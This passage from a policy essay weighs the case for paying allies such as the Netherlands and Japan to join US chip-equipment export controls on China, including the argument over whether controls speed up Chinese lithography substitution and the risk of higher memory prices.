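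But a control can be useful even when the motive for it is commercial. Keeping a lithography machine out of an advanced Chinese chip factory has the same military effect whether or not Applied Materials favors it. Allies also have commercial motives when they refuse to join controls.

The best evidence against a purely commercial explanation is that many of the same people want to restrict American companies too. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, jointly asked House leaders to include both the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit chip sales by American companies such as Nvidia, by 42 votes to 2. It approved MATCH, which would restrict ASML, by a narrower 36 to 8.

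Paying allies could help answer the suspicion that the United States only wants to protect its own toolmakers, because a government with that aim would hardly compensate their competitors. But a subsidy for moving production to the United States would confirm what Grotto's contacts feared. Joint investment in a Dutch or Japanese factory would be much harder to explain as American protectionism.

### Whether controls speed up China's own toolmakers

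If export controls push China to build its own machines, Washington could pay an ally for years of cooperation but benefit from only a few of them. Cytera calls controls ineffective in the medium term and counterproductive in the long run, because the target country often finds a better way to make the product. CSIS's *New Momentum* argues that further limits on DUV machines could speed up Chinese production, and that the United States should export more critical technology to China to keep its leverage.

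Another CSIS paper, Gregory Allen's *True Impact*, gives the most detailed reply. China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls began. A 2015 government roadmap called for China to make half of its 90 nm lithography machines at home by 2020, its own immersion machines before 2025 and its own EUV machines before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States did not control exports of that equipment. Allen therefore doubts that selling China more machines would persuade Beijing to stop developing its own. He argues that if Washington offered China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on supporting its own shipyards.

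Allen accepts that controls made China more eager to replace American technology. After American restrictions nearly crippled the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC began removing American equipment from its supply chain, even though no significant controls applied to it at the time. The project occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. But Chinese toolmakers still had to build machines that worked, and the controls also cut them off from American parts and expertise. Their research spending kept growing fast after 2021, but more slowly than before. Allen acknowledges that stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain the slowdown.

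China has made the least progress in lithography. Chinese toolmakers supplied between 9.6% and 15% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, depending on the estimate. In lithography, domestic production met only about 1% of China's needs by spring 2026, according to *New Momentum*. ASML's chief executive said in October that Chinese progress was still not significant.

China is making some progress, however. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips and using it to make 7 nm ones. China is therefore getting close to a target it was supposed to meet before 2025. A test is still far from mass production, which requires a machine to run reliably day and night and align every layer precisely. AI chips are easier to replace than the machines that make them, and James reports that Chinese ones were already taking over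 the domestic market when the first H200s arrived.

Both sides cite the 1% figure, but it doesn't strongly support either case. It comes from a market where Chinese chipmakers could still buy most of ASML's immersion machines, so few had a reason to accept an inferior Chinese one. It therefore can't show how quickly domestic suppliers would improve if ASML had to stop selling to China. Allen's data have the same limitation because they end in 2024, when the controls were still narrow.

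The bargain depends on how much additional substitution an ally's new control would cause. China already requires its chip factories to buy half of their equipment at home, and that rule will remain whatever the Dutch decide. Allen argues that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of tough controls, including Chinese investment in substitutes, and few of the benefits. If that is right, it makes sense to pay allies to close the gaps in the present controls.

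*New Momentum* identifies a more immediate cost, which is higher memory prices. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, and the AI boom has already caused a worldwide memory shortage. Prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Suddenly ending sales and servicing of the machines would reduce Chinese output and raise prices further for everyone, including American companies building data centres. Samsung and SK Hynix would probably gain from higher prices, so South Korea might need less compensation, but the Netherlands would not benefit in the same way.

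### What better design can fix

Several of these objections are about how Washington might pay. It can discourage allies from holding out by giving early joiners terms as good as latecomers get. It can answer the suspicion that its motives are commercial by supporting factories and research in allied countries. Doubts about its promises matter much less if the benefits arrive before the ally's control takes effect than if they are due years from now. Until BIS has rebuilt its staff, a simple bargain over a few clearly defined machines is safer than an elaborate one.

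Allies' dependence on Chinese minerals limits what incentives can achieve. Washington could compensate allies for a ban on servicing the machines in a few advanced factories if China was likely to respond as mildly as it did in 2023. But it has nothing to offer that would make up for a long rare-earth embargo, so it cannot win their support for a control likely to provoke one until they have other suppliers.

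The substitution argument is the only one that could defeat every incentive, however well designed, because if it is right, the controls Washington is buying will soon be worthless. Washington could limit its losses by paying year by year and stopping once Chinese machines were good enough. But anyone convinced that controls mainly help Chinese toolmakers should object just as strongly to the MATCH Act, since controls obtained by threats would help those toolmakers as much as controls Washington had paid for.
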